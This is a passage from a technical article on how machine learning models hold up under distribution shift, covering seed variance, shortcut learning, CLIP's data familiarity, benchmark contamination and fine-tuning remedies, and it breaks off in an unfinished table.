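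Scores for the copies of ResNet-50 varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photos as on ordinary ones. On pixelated photos, the range within two standard deviations of the mean was about 15% to 24.5%. Scores on ordinary photos did not reliably predict scores on corrupted ones. The seed mattered much less for brightness and for ObjectNet, so the effect depends on the type of shift. These results are compatible with accuracy on the line, a pattern seen across models whose ordinary scores differ widely. The copies here have nearly equal ordinary scores but differ in how far they fall from the line.

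In a smaller medical experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random start of the last stage, and tested them on a type of camera absent from training. Their AUCs varied more on the 287 images from the new camera than on the 3,712 ordinary test images, and the difference in sample size does not easily explain this (p = 0.007). Two versions had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that referred every patient above some risk threshold would therefore refer different patients depending on which version it received.

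Ten versions of a skin-condition classifier gave weaker evidence. Their accuracy varied across skin types, but the variation looked larger than expected by chance for only one of the four types examined (p = 0.03). One such result in four comparisons is not very surprising, and D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

They also found the effect in language models, where they could measure reliance on one shortcut. They trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. Every version's ratings correlated closely with human ratings, at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how closely each version's associations between professions and gender matched the actual share of women in those jobs. Those correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

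Operators should therefore treat a retrained model as a new one that has to pass the stress tests again, even if the data, code and test score are unchanged. If several versions tie on the ordinary test, a team can pick the one that does best under stress without losing accuracy on the ordinary test.

### Searching for the cases where better models do worse

Many researchers took accuracy on the line as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that average accuracy was hiding these shortcuts, so they built a search method, OODSelect, to check.

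They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per benchmark and recorded which unfamiliar examples each one got right. Let aᵢ be model i's accuracy on familiar data, and let zᵢⱼ be 1 if it classifies unfamiliar example j correctly and 0 if not. OODSelect looks for a subset of S examples on which the models that do best on familiar data do worst. Trying every subset would take far too long, so each example gets a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to minimise

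corr(a, b) + c · (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)², where bᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ sⱼ / Σⱼ sⱼ.

The first term is the correlation across models between familiar accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples, both on the probit scale. The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size. The researchers used 60% of the models to select examples, 20% to tune the search, and the remaining 20% to measure the final correlation.

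The table gives the largest subset with a reported correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The last column covers a comparison set of the same size, made up of the examples models most often got wrong.

| Unfamiliar data | Subset, as share of all examples | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset | Correlation, hardest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a fifth source | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
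| Online comments (CivilComments) | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 (Camelyon) | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Photos from another collection (VLCS) | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 (Camelyon) | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Wildlife at a new camera site (Terra Incognita) | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
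| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

These sizes lie behind a striking statement by Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers. In Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, she says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". (The paper rounds the chest X-ray share to 75%.)

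The results support a slightly weaker claim. A correlation of −0.46 means that better models tend to do worse, but the best model need not come last. The reversal is much stronger on smaller subsets, such as 40,000 of the X-rays (56%), where the correlation is −0.97.

A subset's size also overstates how many cases are affected. Before the probit transformation, the covariance for a subset is the average of its examples' covariances, and an image that every model gets right contributes zero. If better models do worse on 100 images and every model gets another 900 right, the correlation is negative across all 1,000. So the 77% figure does not mean that better models gave worse diagnoses to 77% of patients.

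### Are the selected cases shortcuts, hard cases or wrong labels?

OODSelect searches for failures, so it is expected to find some. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore ran several checks. The reversal held for models that had not been used to select the examples, and for chest X-rays it held even when those models came from different design families. Random subsets of any reasonable size kept the usual positive correlation. Choosing the images least like the training data did not reproduce the reversals either, so dissimilarity alone does not explain them.

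For chest X-rays, comments and hospital 4, the correlation on the hardest examples is strongly positive at the sizes in the table, so difficulty alone can't explain the reversal. For VLCS and Terra Incognita, the two columns are close enough that difficulty alone might explain it. At small sizes, the comparison with the hardest examples is of very little use, because accuracy on images that every model gets wrong can't correlate with anything.

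Rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few extreme models, is positive for PACS and for hospital 5 at the sizes in the table. This raises another doubt about the researchers' conclusions, though they say the conclusions hold under rank correlation.

None of these checks rules out wrong labels. On mislabeled examples in a yes-or-no task, a model that gives the correct answer 90% of the time will score 10%, while one that gives it 70% of the time will score 30%. The better model scores lower on these examples, which is the pattern OODSelect searches for. The chest X-ray sources also followed different annotation guidelines, so a model that had learned one set of rules well could score lower under another without using any shortcut.

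There is some evidence against this explanation. General vision-language models, which weren't trained specifically for these tasks, showed a correlation of 0.94 on the selected X-rays. If most of the subset's labels were wrong, the better of these models should have done worse on it too. Salaudeen and colleagues also found that chest X-ray models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest, which gives doctors something specific to check. Having radiologists relabel a few hundred of the selected images would be a more direct test. Until someone does that, the reversal is well supported for the X-rays and comments, and shortcuts are a plausible cause.

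### Training against shortcuts

General models also use shortcuts. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from 11,225 questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o identified 1,717 of these errors that a shortcut might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194. In one of the paper's illustrations, an umbrella leads a model to answer that the weather is rainy although the sun is plainly out. For each case, the researchers generated images with and without the misleading cue and kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the score of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

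None of the 15 models tested, all available by mid-2025, beat random guessing (40.7%) on the 124 original images. This exaggerates the models' weakness, because the images were selected after a strong model got them wrong. The generated images are a somewhat fairer test, though they were also filtered. On those, the best model, o4-mini, scored 51.5%, compared with 82.0% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

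Yang and colleagues then trained two smaller models on generated images with misleading cues and tested them on kinds of cue that were not in the training data.

| Model and training | Unseen misleading cues | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B, no extra training | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, misleading images | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, misleading and ordinary images | 71.2% | 64.7% |
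| Qwen-2.5-7B, no extra training | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, misleading images | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, misleading and ordinary images | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The gains carried over to new cues, but the models lost 14 to 17 points on ordinary images. Extra training on ordinary images alone lowered that score by only one or two points, so the loss comes from training on the misleading ones. Yang and colleagues infer that part of the models' normal performance depends on shortcuts. The models may instead have learned a new shortcut. The most obvious cue pointed to a wrong answer throughout the misleading set, so a model that had learned to discount obvious cues would do well there and badly on ordinary images. Under either explanation, the loss could outweigh the gain for a narrow system used mostly on ordinary cases.

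Other correction methods target one known shortcut. Delzer and Bender compared five of them on nine versions of five image datasets, most with 800 training images and as few as eight examples of a rare group. On the tissue images described earlier, the uncorrected network averaged 55.3% across the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised the average to 63.2%, and worst-group training raised it to 72.6%. The best method, which penalises the network for responding to the internal signal that encodes the shortcut, reached 81.3%.

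Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine comparisons. It generates altered images that change the network's answer, then asks a teacher whether the right answer has changed too. If only the shortcut has changed, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The teacher in these tests was a model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. On a version of the tissue data with a less extreme imbalance, the method left the average at 75.4% and lowered accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%, while retraining the last layer raised the average to 81.8%. Bender also helped to develop the method.

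The practical obstacles to using these methods may matter more than how the methods rank. Four of the five require labels showing which images contain the shortcut, and an automated tool for producing those labels failed to give usable ones in four of the nine comparisons. Developers also have to choose settings using validation data, and when a rare group has only two validation images, one image changes that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points.

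### The case for local models

However, a cue that is valid in one hospital may be worth using if the model will only ever work there. In the first example, if the cows will always stand on grass, ignoring the background lowers accuracy by five points.

Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, makes a version of this argument in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022). He expects models based on biology to work everywhere. But a model that predicts readmissions depends on how a hospital admits, tests and discharges people, so he would be suspicious if the same one worked in both Palo Alto and Mumbai. He wants hospitals to share recipes for building models, then each train and test their own.

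Some evidence supports him. *Machine Learning in Health Care* (2019) mentions a model of *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection, at two academic medical centres. Some of the top risk factors at one centre were protective at the other, so a model that treated those factors the same way at both would be wrong at one of them. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (2022) reports that performance fell when a model moved to another hospital, and favours using the same design at each site but training it separately. Local work is expensive, though. The 2019 article reports a cost of $220,000 to develop, validate and integrate one tool that identified patients at high risk of dialysis.

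Data can also change within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 detector on chest X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from the same collection as its training data, which ran until February 2021, and 0.67 on a second collection that ran until January 2022. A hospital that relies on a local cue therefore has to keep checking that the cue still works.

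Local testing can also miss a shortcut that fails locally. A model that relies on ink marks or chest tubes would pass a test on a hospital's own past images, because those images already show the results of doctors' decisions. The shortcut would fail when the hospital used the model on patients no doctor had yet assessed. A fair local test has to use images taken at the point in a patient's care where the model will be used.

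## Whether broader training data removes the problem

Developers can train one model on data so large and varied that it should rarely receive inputs unlike its training data, rather than train a separate model for each site. Many narrow systems now start from such a model. How well this works depends on what the extra data change.

Broad data can help in two ways, which can be distinguished using the formula for training error, Σ p(x) · L(x), where p(x) is the probability of input x in the training data and L(x) is the model's loss on it. Suppose a vehicle classifier has trained only on daylight photos, so that p(x) is zero for night photos. Adding night photos makes p(x) positive for them, and training then reduces the loss on them. Adding more varied daylight photos could also reduce L(x) for night photos, even though p(x) is still zero, if they teach the model more about the shapes of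 vehicles. Only this second effect helps with conditions that nobody thought to include in the data.

Both effects raise the score on a night test, so the score alone can't separate them. An experimenter has to remove everything that resembles the test from the training data, retrain the model from scratch, and compare it with a model trained on a random sample of the same size, since having less data might itself lower the score. If the retrained model scores about as well as the comparison model, it has learned features that transfer, whereas a much lower score means the earlier success came from familiarity with similar examples.

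### From ImageNet to CLIP

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) showed in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that even small changes in test data could lower the accuracy of the models of that time. They built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 photos, using the same website, a similar period and the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model dropped from 83% to 72%.

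Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new photos were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, the models scored almost the same as on the original test. Chance can't explain the drop, because a test of that size is accurate to within about one point. Years of tuning models to the old test can't explain it either. Tuning would have helped newer models more on the old photos than on the new ones, but each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

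*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Training places each image close to its caption in a shared numerical space. CLIP can then classify a photo by finding the closest of several phrases, such as "a photo of a banana", without training on ImageNet's labels. On seven shifted versions of ImageNet, CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on shifted ones by up to 75%.

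Shrinking the gap by 75% makes the drop in accuracy much smaller but doesn't remove it. If an older model scored 76% on ordinary photos and 36% on shifted ones, a 75% smaller gap would mean 66% on the shifted photos, so the shift would still cause errors on one photo in ten.

CLIP also did badly on the simple task of reading handwritten digits. It got only 88% right on MNIST, a classic test set, and a basic statistical model working on raw pixels did better. The basic model had an advantage because it had trained on such digits. This also explains CLIP's low score, since a search found almost no similar images in its training data. Radford and colleagues called it naive to hope that a large enough collection would make all data in-distribution.

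CLIP differed from earlier models in learning from captions as well as in its training data. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP-style models on ImageNet photos with captions and found them no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same photos. CLIP's robustness therefore likely came from its training data.

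### Retraining CLIP without the familiar images

One group of researchers has run the separating experiment twice on LAION, a public collection of web images similar to CLIP's original training data, and got apparently opposite results.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested CLIP on sketches of ImageNet objects. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of these sketches, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. For each sketch, the researchers deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet training image was. This removed about 8 million of 201 million images and left the sketches as different from CLIP's training data as they are from ImageNet's.

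When retrained without close matches to the test sketches, CLIP scored 44.8% on them, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary photos would be expected to score about 14%. Close matches therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage, and better features seemed a likelier explanation for the rest.

However, the deletion removed only sketches that closely resembled the test sketches, and left millions of other drawings in the training data. A model tested on a sketch of a dog might still have trained on sketches of cats and horses.

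*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) therefore removed the whole style from the training data. The researchers labelled thousands of images by hand as photos, as "renditions" such as drawings and paintings, or as ambiguous. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest of the collection, set strictly enough that 98% of the images accepted as photos really were photos. This gave them 57 million photos to train a new CLIP on. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two styles.

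| Training data, about 57 million images | Accuracy on photos | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photos only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photos, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions such as drawings in its training data, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on these images but kept all its accuracy on photos. Most of its apparent robustness to them came from having trained on similar images.

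The two studies are consistent if CLIP can combine a familiar style with a familiar object. After training on photos of dogs and sketches of other animals, it can recognize sketches of dogs fairly well. It does much worse when the style is new.

Models also learned some transferable features from broad data. The photo-only model's 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes, and models trained on more photos needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. These models were small, and their largest training set was a fraction of the size of CLIP's. But the photo-only models reached about 40% of the comparison models' accuracy on most rendition tests, whether they trained on 4 million images or 57 million, so there is no sign that more photos alone would close the gap.

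If the training data already cover the conditions in which a system will work, it makes no difference to the operator whether the model generalises or was trained on those conditions. This is a strong argument for using broad data, and it holds for anything common on the public web. It is much weaker for a factory's own camera, an unpublished form or a product released last week.

### Standard tests have become familiar

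Robustness is also hard to measure because many of the tests are no longer new to the models. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* that CLIP's training data probably cover most of the usual benchmarks. They tried to approximate a CLIP with less exposure to such data by "unlearning", training the model until it could no longer distinguish one benchmark's images from random noise. Accuracy on that benchmark's clip art fell from 64.3% to 53.0%, and on its sketches from 57.9% to 45.5%. However, average accuracy on 33 other datasets also fell, from 51.1% to 45.5%, so the procedure removed more than intended. Retraining without the data gives cleaner evidence but takes much more computation.

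A model can misclassify an image even when its training data includes similar ones. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) compared two ways to predict whether a CLIP-based model would classify an image correctly after further training on other domains. The image's similarity to its nearest match in the original training data predicted accuracy only weakly. How closely the original CLIP had matched the image to its correct label predicted accuracy much better, with accuracy close to zero for the worst-matched images and nearly perfect for the best-matched.

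They used this second measure to split five standard benchmarks into a part that CLIP had already learned well and a part that it hadn't. Recent methods for improving robustness did very well on the first part, sometimes better than a model trained directly on the target domain. All methods did poorly on the second part, where the recent ones were no better than a combination of older ones. The second part also includes images that are hard for other reasons, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain all of the poor results. Still, much of the apparent progress on these benchmarks seems to have come from the starting model.

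### Distortions that are rare on the web

The best evidence that scale helps vision models comes from *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), a test designed to be new to them. Blurred and grainy photos, once a standard test of robustness, are common online, so *LAION-C* introduced six stranger distortions. One rebuilds the photo as a mosaic of smaller pictures, for example, and another covers it with unrelated image patches. The task was to sort the distorted photos into 16 broad categories, such as dogs, boats and fruit.

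The table shows results for one large model trained on about two billion web images. The model classified 99.8% of the undistorted photos correctly. The last column gives its accuracy after extra training on 336,000 images with these same distortions.

| Distortion | Before training on it | After training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Patches ("stickers") | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
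| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The last column helps to separate images that were unfamiliar to the model from images that were impossible to classify. Accuracy averaged 57% across the six distortions, about 43 points lower than on the undistorted photos. Training on the distortions raised it to 88%, recovering about 30 of the lost points, so those images must still have contained enough information to classify them. The other 12 or so points may come from images in which the distortion hid the object completely.

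People also found these images hard, so the losses are not clear evidence against scale. Li and colleagues tested 19 people in a laboratory, showing them each image for 2.5 seconds, and compared them with 58 vision models. On patches, geometric shapes and the checkerboard, the best model easily beat the best person. On the other three distortions they were about level, although people were ahead on the strongest vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had beaten models by a wide margin on similar tests.

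The models had almost certainly not trained on these distortions, so the improvement can't all come from familiarity with them. The large losses in the table don't contradict this, because the researchers set the strongest level of each distortion so high that people or a standard model could only guess. Scale has made vision models much better at handling strange images, perhaps better than people, but they are still less accurate on strange images than on ordinary ones.

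Models and people also tended to make different mistakes, so an image that looks easy to a person checking the model's work may be one the model gets wrong.

### Robots in snow and on stairs

Tests with laboratory distortions are a poor substitute for tests in actual deployment. In *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) tested five navigation models on real robots. An operator first drove the robot along a route while it recorded pictures. The model then compared the current camera view with those pictures and output the next point to drive to, until it predicted that the robot had reached the place where the last picture was taken.

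The table gives the average distance left to the goal, in metres, for the four models that ran in all of these settings.

| Model | Office loop (28 m, 10 trials) | Stairs (6 m, 3 trials) | Snowy car park (19 m, 3 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 9.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| ViNT | 3.5 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
| NoMaD | 7.2 | 0.5 | 10.8 |
| NaviBridger | 17.2 | 1.5 | 4.8 |

In the snow, the simplest model, GNM, finished about a metre from the goal. The others stopped much further away, with ViNT and NoMaD about ten metres short on average. All four models predicted in every snow trial that the robot had arrived, so an operator relying on that signal would have had no warning that it had stopped short.

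The results don't closely match how unfamiliar each place was. GNM did much worse in an ordinary office than in the snow. Five of its ten office trials ended in a collision, and the snowy, open car park probably had fewer things to hit. The stairs trials went well, but the researchers ran them with a four-legged robot that had its own collision avoidance, which the tracked robot used in the office and the snow lacked. In another indoor test, where the robot had to choose the right doorway among several similar ones, most models failed even with the four-legged robot. Repeated features seem to have caused at least as much trouble as snow.

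The trial is also a weak test of scale. GNM and ViNT had trained on only 70 and 80 hours of driving data, and Guerrier and colleagues suspect that the more complex models had too little data to benefit from their designs. Each model was run only three times in the snow, so more runs could easily change the ranking. The trial does show that the label "foundation model" is little evidence that a model's training data were broad enough for the job.

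### Medical exams and patient records

Language models are trained on more varied material than any of these vision systems, yet they too seem to do much worse on real clinical text than on medical exams. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reported that a leading model scored as high as 92 on exams but 44.8% on BRIDGE, a benchmark from the hospital group Mass General Brigham. According to the article, this score means the model could handle fewer than half of the clinical tasks.

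*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using text from health records, case reports and online consultations. Each task has its own main metric, and the overall score is the plain average of all 87, so it doesn't show how evenly a model performs across tasks. A model could reach 45 by scoring about 45 on every task, or by scoring 90 on about half of them and zero on the rest.

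The exam score and the BRIDGE score are also on different scales. Guessing gets a quarter of four-option exam questions right on average, but it scores close to zero when the task is to find the phrases in a doctor's note that name a symptom. A good summary can also score well below 100 if the metric compares its wording with a single reference summary. The 47-point difference therefore can't be read as a loss of accuracy.

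The tasks also differ. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* compares judging a model by its exam results to judging a driver by a written test on traffic rules. Exams mostly require medical knowledge, while BRIDGE includes billing codes, triage and extracting details from notes. A model could have all the necessary medical knowledge and still lose points for applying different coding rules from the annotators.

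One result from Wu and colleagues suggests that this happens often. Giving the models five randomly chosen worked examples of each task improved the scores of 91 of the 95 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the best score without examples, rose from 44.8 to 53.4, and the best score with examples was 55.5. Five random examples can't teach a model much medicine, but they show the expected format and how annotators distinguish between labels, so between eight and nine points of the apparent gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash probably came from how the task was presented rather than from a lack of medical knowledge.

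Unfamiliar language may still explain part of the remaining problem. Doctors' notes are full of abbreviations and fragments, and privacy rules keep most of these notes off the public web. To test this directly, clinicians could write out the abbreviations and complete the sentences in the same notes, and researchers could ask the models the same questions about both versions. Any difference in the results would come from the language of the notes, since the task and the scoring would be the same.

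These results also offer some evidence that scale helps. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, and newer generations usually beat older ones, though Llama 4 Scout scored 35.1 and the older Llama 3.3 scored 39.9. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores understate what current models can do.

### Code that the model may have seen before

Familiarity is an especially serious concern with coding models because public test problems often appear online with their solutions. If both end up in the training data, a model can reproduce the answer without being able to solve the problem. Researchers call this benchmark contamination.

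Whether overlap between training and test data inflates a score depends on whether the training data includes the answers. Radford and colleagues checked CLIP against 35 image datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2% with its training data, which rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. On a test of guessing the country where a photo was taken, 21.5% of the photos overlapped, but this added only 0.2 points. The captions often didn't mention the place, so CLIP had seen many of these photos without the answers. A test question based on a repaired bug in a public code repository is more likely to inflate a score, because the repository's later history contains the repair.

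The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test problems. This needs access to the data, and a search for matching text will miss a solution reworded or translated into another programming language. Another method is to change a problem's names, numbers or details so that the published solution no longer works. A model that solves the original but not an equally hard variant has probably memorised something.

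A third method uses publication dates. Models often score lower on problems published after their training data end. This may be because they have not trained on those problems or because the newer problems are harder. Comparing two models whose data end at different times helps separate these explanations. Suppose model A's data end in December and model B's in the following June. B leads by 3 points on problems from before December and by 4 on problems from after June, but by 14 on problems from the months between. Harder problems would lower both scores, and a generally better model would lead by a similar amount throughout. The extra 10 points or so therefore probably come from material that only B had trained on.

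Evaluators can also avoid contamination by writing new problems, using private repositories or inventing a programming language. Each option changes more than how familiar the tasks are to the model. For example, a company's private code may be larger and worse documented than a popular public project, so evaluators should choose public and private tasks that take experienced engineers about the same time. They should also use the same harness for both sets, since the harness alone can change coding scores.

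To test a model on an invented language, the evaluator can put the language's manual in the model's input and set the same problems in Python for comparison. If the model solves 90% in Python and 30% in the new language, it can clearly solve most of the problems, but the drop may only mean that the new language is awkward to write. As with distorted photos, the evaluator can check this by training a copy of the model on the language and measuring how much of the drop disappears.

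A changed library is a harder case, because broad training data can mislead the model. Suppose a library renames a function in version 3, when the web already contains 10,000 uses of the old name. This is a concept shift, meaning that the same request now has a different right answer. A model trained before the release has seen no examples of the new name. A model trained a year later might have seen 100, but it will still tend to write the old name unless its input indicates version 3. Adding more old code to the training data would only strengthen that tendency, so it would help more to include a few lines of the current documentation in the model's input.

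## What specialising a model does to its robustness

A team that starts from a broadly trained model often fine-tunes it, which means training it further on examples of the team's own task. For an image classifier, the team keeps the layers that turn an image into features and replaces the output layer, which turns features into labels, with a new one that starts with random weights. It then trains the whole network on its labelled examples, changing every weight in small steps, until accuracy on held-out examples stops improving.

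The loss covers only the new examples, so nothing in this process protects accuracy on other inputs. The network may learn a shortcut from the new data, but it can become less robust even if the data contain no shortcut.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) use a linear model to explain why a fine-tuned model can perform poorly on inputs unlike its new training examples. In a tiny version of their model, each input has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is x₁ + x₂. The original model computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The new output layer multiplies this feature by v. The model would be perfect with v = 1, but v starts at 0, and x₂ is zero in all the new training examples.

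Training changes v and b₁ together. The update to b₂ is proportional to x₂, which is zero in training, so b₂ stays at 1. If the steps are small, v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of −1. Training ends when v · b₁ = 1, which puts v at about 0.79 and b₁ at about 1.27. The model gets every training example right, but when x₁ is zero it outputs 0.79x₂ instead of x₂. If v had started at 3, it would output 2.85x₂.

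Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. The features change in the directions that the new data cover and stay the same in all others, but a single output layer has to work with both. They prove that, in their linear setting, the resulting error persists throughout training, so stopping early doesn't remove it.

### Training the output layer first

The error in the example comes from the poor starting value of v, which suggests a simple remedy:

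1. Freeze every layer except the new output layer.
2. Train the output layer on the new examples.
3. Unfreeze the other layers and train the whole network from there.

In the example, the second step brings v to 1. The error is then zero, so the third step changes nothing and the model is right for every input.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten shifts in image data. In one, they trained networks to classify sketches and tested them on photos, clip art and paintings. In another, they trained the networks on satellite images of North America and tested them on images of Africa and Europe.

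| Training | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| All layers at once | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The two-step method did best on average in both columns. Full fine-tuning trailed output-layer training by seven points on unfamiliar data, but most of that gap came from three of the ten tests, where the differences were 18 to 24 points. Across the other seven, the average difference was about one point. Full fine-tuning beat output-layer training on two test sets built to imitate the familiar data closely.

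Measurements of the features partly support the explanation. On one dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images about 13% further than those of unfamiliar ones. The explanation predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is modest, probably because real images share many features. The two-step method moved both sets of features about a twentieth as far.

Freezing a model's pretrained features works only if they already suit the task. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026) adapted a general vision model to distinguish 394 fonts. Training only the output layer gave 36.6% accuracy, while full fine-tuning gave more than 93%.

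### Averaging the original and tuned weights

Another remedy comes from Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*:

1. Save the original model's weights, θ₀.
2. Fine-tune the model as usual to get new weights, θ₁.
3. Set every weight to (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, where α is between 0 and 1.

With α = 0.5, a weight that went from 0.2 to 0.6 in fine-tuning ends up at 0.4. This produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than the original. The researchers tested this on CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, measuring accuracy on ImageNet and five shifted test sets.

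| CLIP model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned, all layers | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Averaged, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost ten points but lowered it on the shifted sets by almost five. Averaging kept the whole ImageNet gain and raised accuracy on the shifted sets above its level before fine-tuning.

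These results also show that a random output layer can't be the only cause of lost robustness. Wortsman and colleagues started their output layer from CLIP's own matching of images to class names, and full fine-tuning still made the model less accurate on the shifted sets. The size of the training steps also had a large effect. Two settings gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but their accuracies on shifted data differed by as much as 8 points, so held-out accuracy was again a poor guide to robustness.

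Averaging works here because one network was trained starting from the other's weights. Averaging two networks trained separately from random starts gives a network no better than guessing. The method also needs access to the weights and an original model that can already attempt the task. The experiments covered only image classification. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) has since applied the method to language models. It raised the chance that at least one of several attempts solves a maths problem, but that isn't evidence of robustness to unfamiliar inputs.

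### Restricting the rank of the update

Developers can also limit the rank of the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model. The change to a layer is a matrix, and its rank is the number of independent directions in which it acts. An unrestricted change to a 1,000-by-1,000 layer has a million adjustable numbers, while a change of rank 8, written as the product of two thin matrices, has 16,000. The usual form of this technique is LoRA.

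A low rank alone doesn't seem to make a model more accurate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at recognising unsafe prompts in familiar data, with 15 runs of each. With well-chosen learning rates, they scored 84.45% and 84.07%, which were equivalent by the study's statistical tests. The better learning rate had raised LoRA's score by almost two points, so comparisons that use badly chosen rates may mostly measure the effect of the rate.

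Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, use a more targeted restriction, which changes only the output layer:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way on 80% of the training data.
2. Run it on the other 20%. Give each example a weight proportional to e^(γu), where u is the probability the model assigned to wrong labels and γ sets how strongly errors count.
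3. Find the k directions in which the features of these weighted examples vary most.
4. Learn a correction to the model's output scores that uses only those k directions, starting from zero.

The method needs no labels for the groups of cases on which the model fails. On a set of bird photos with misleading backgrounds, a model trained in the ordinary way scored 84.1% on average and 69.1% on the worst group. An unrestricted correction to the output layer raised these scores to 92.0% and 82.0%, while the rank-limited correction raised them to 93.7% and 90.1%. On chest X-rays, the rank-limited correction raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.3%, but average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.6%.

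All of these figures come from groups that were already present in training, so none measures accuracy on unfamiliar data. The correction can't supply features that the model never learned. Gourabathina and colleagues also acknowledge that wrong labels can distort it, since a mislabelled example looks like a confident error and gets a large weight.

### Specialised models against their own originals

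Specialisation is harder to justify because it does not reliably produce the best model for the job. The cleanest test compares a specialised model with the general model it came from, using the same prompts. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 19 medical benchmarks with checkable answers. Its scores are win rates, which rank models against one another, not accuracies.

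| General model | Win rate | Medical version | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
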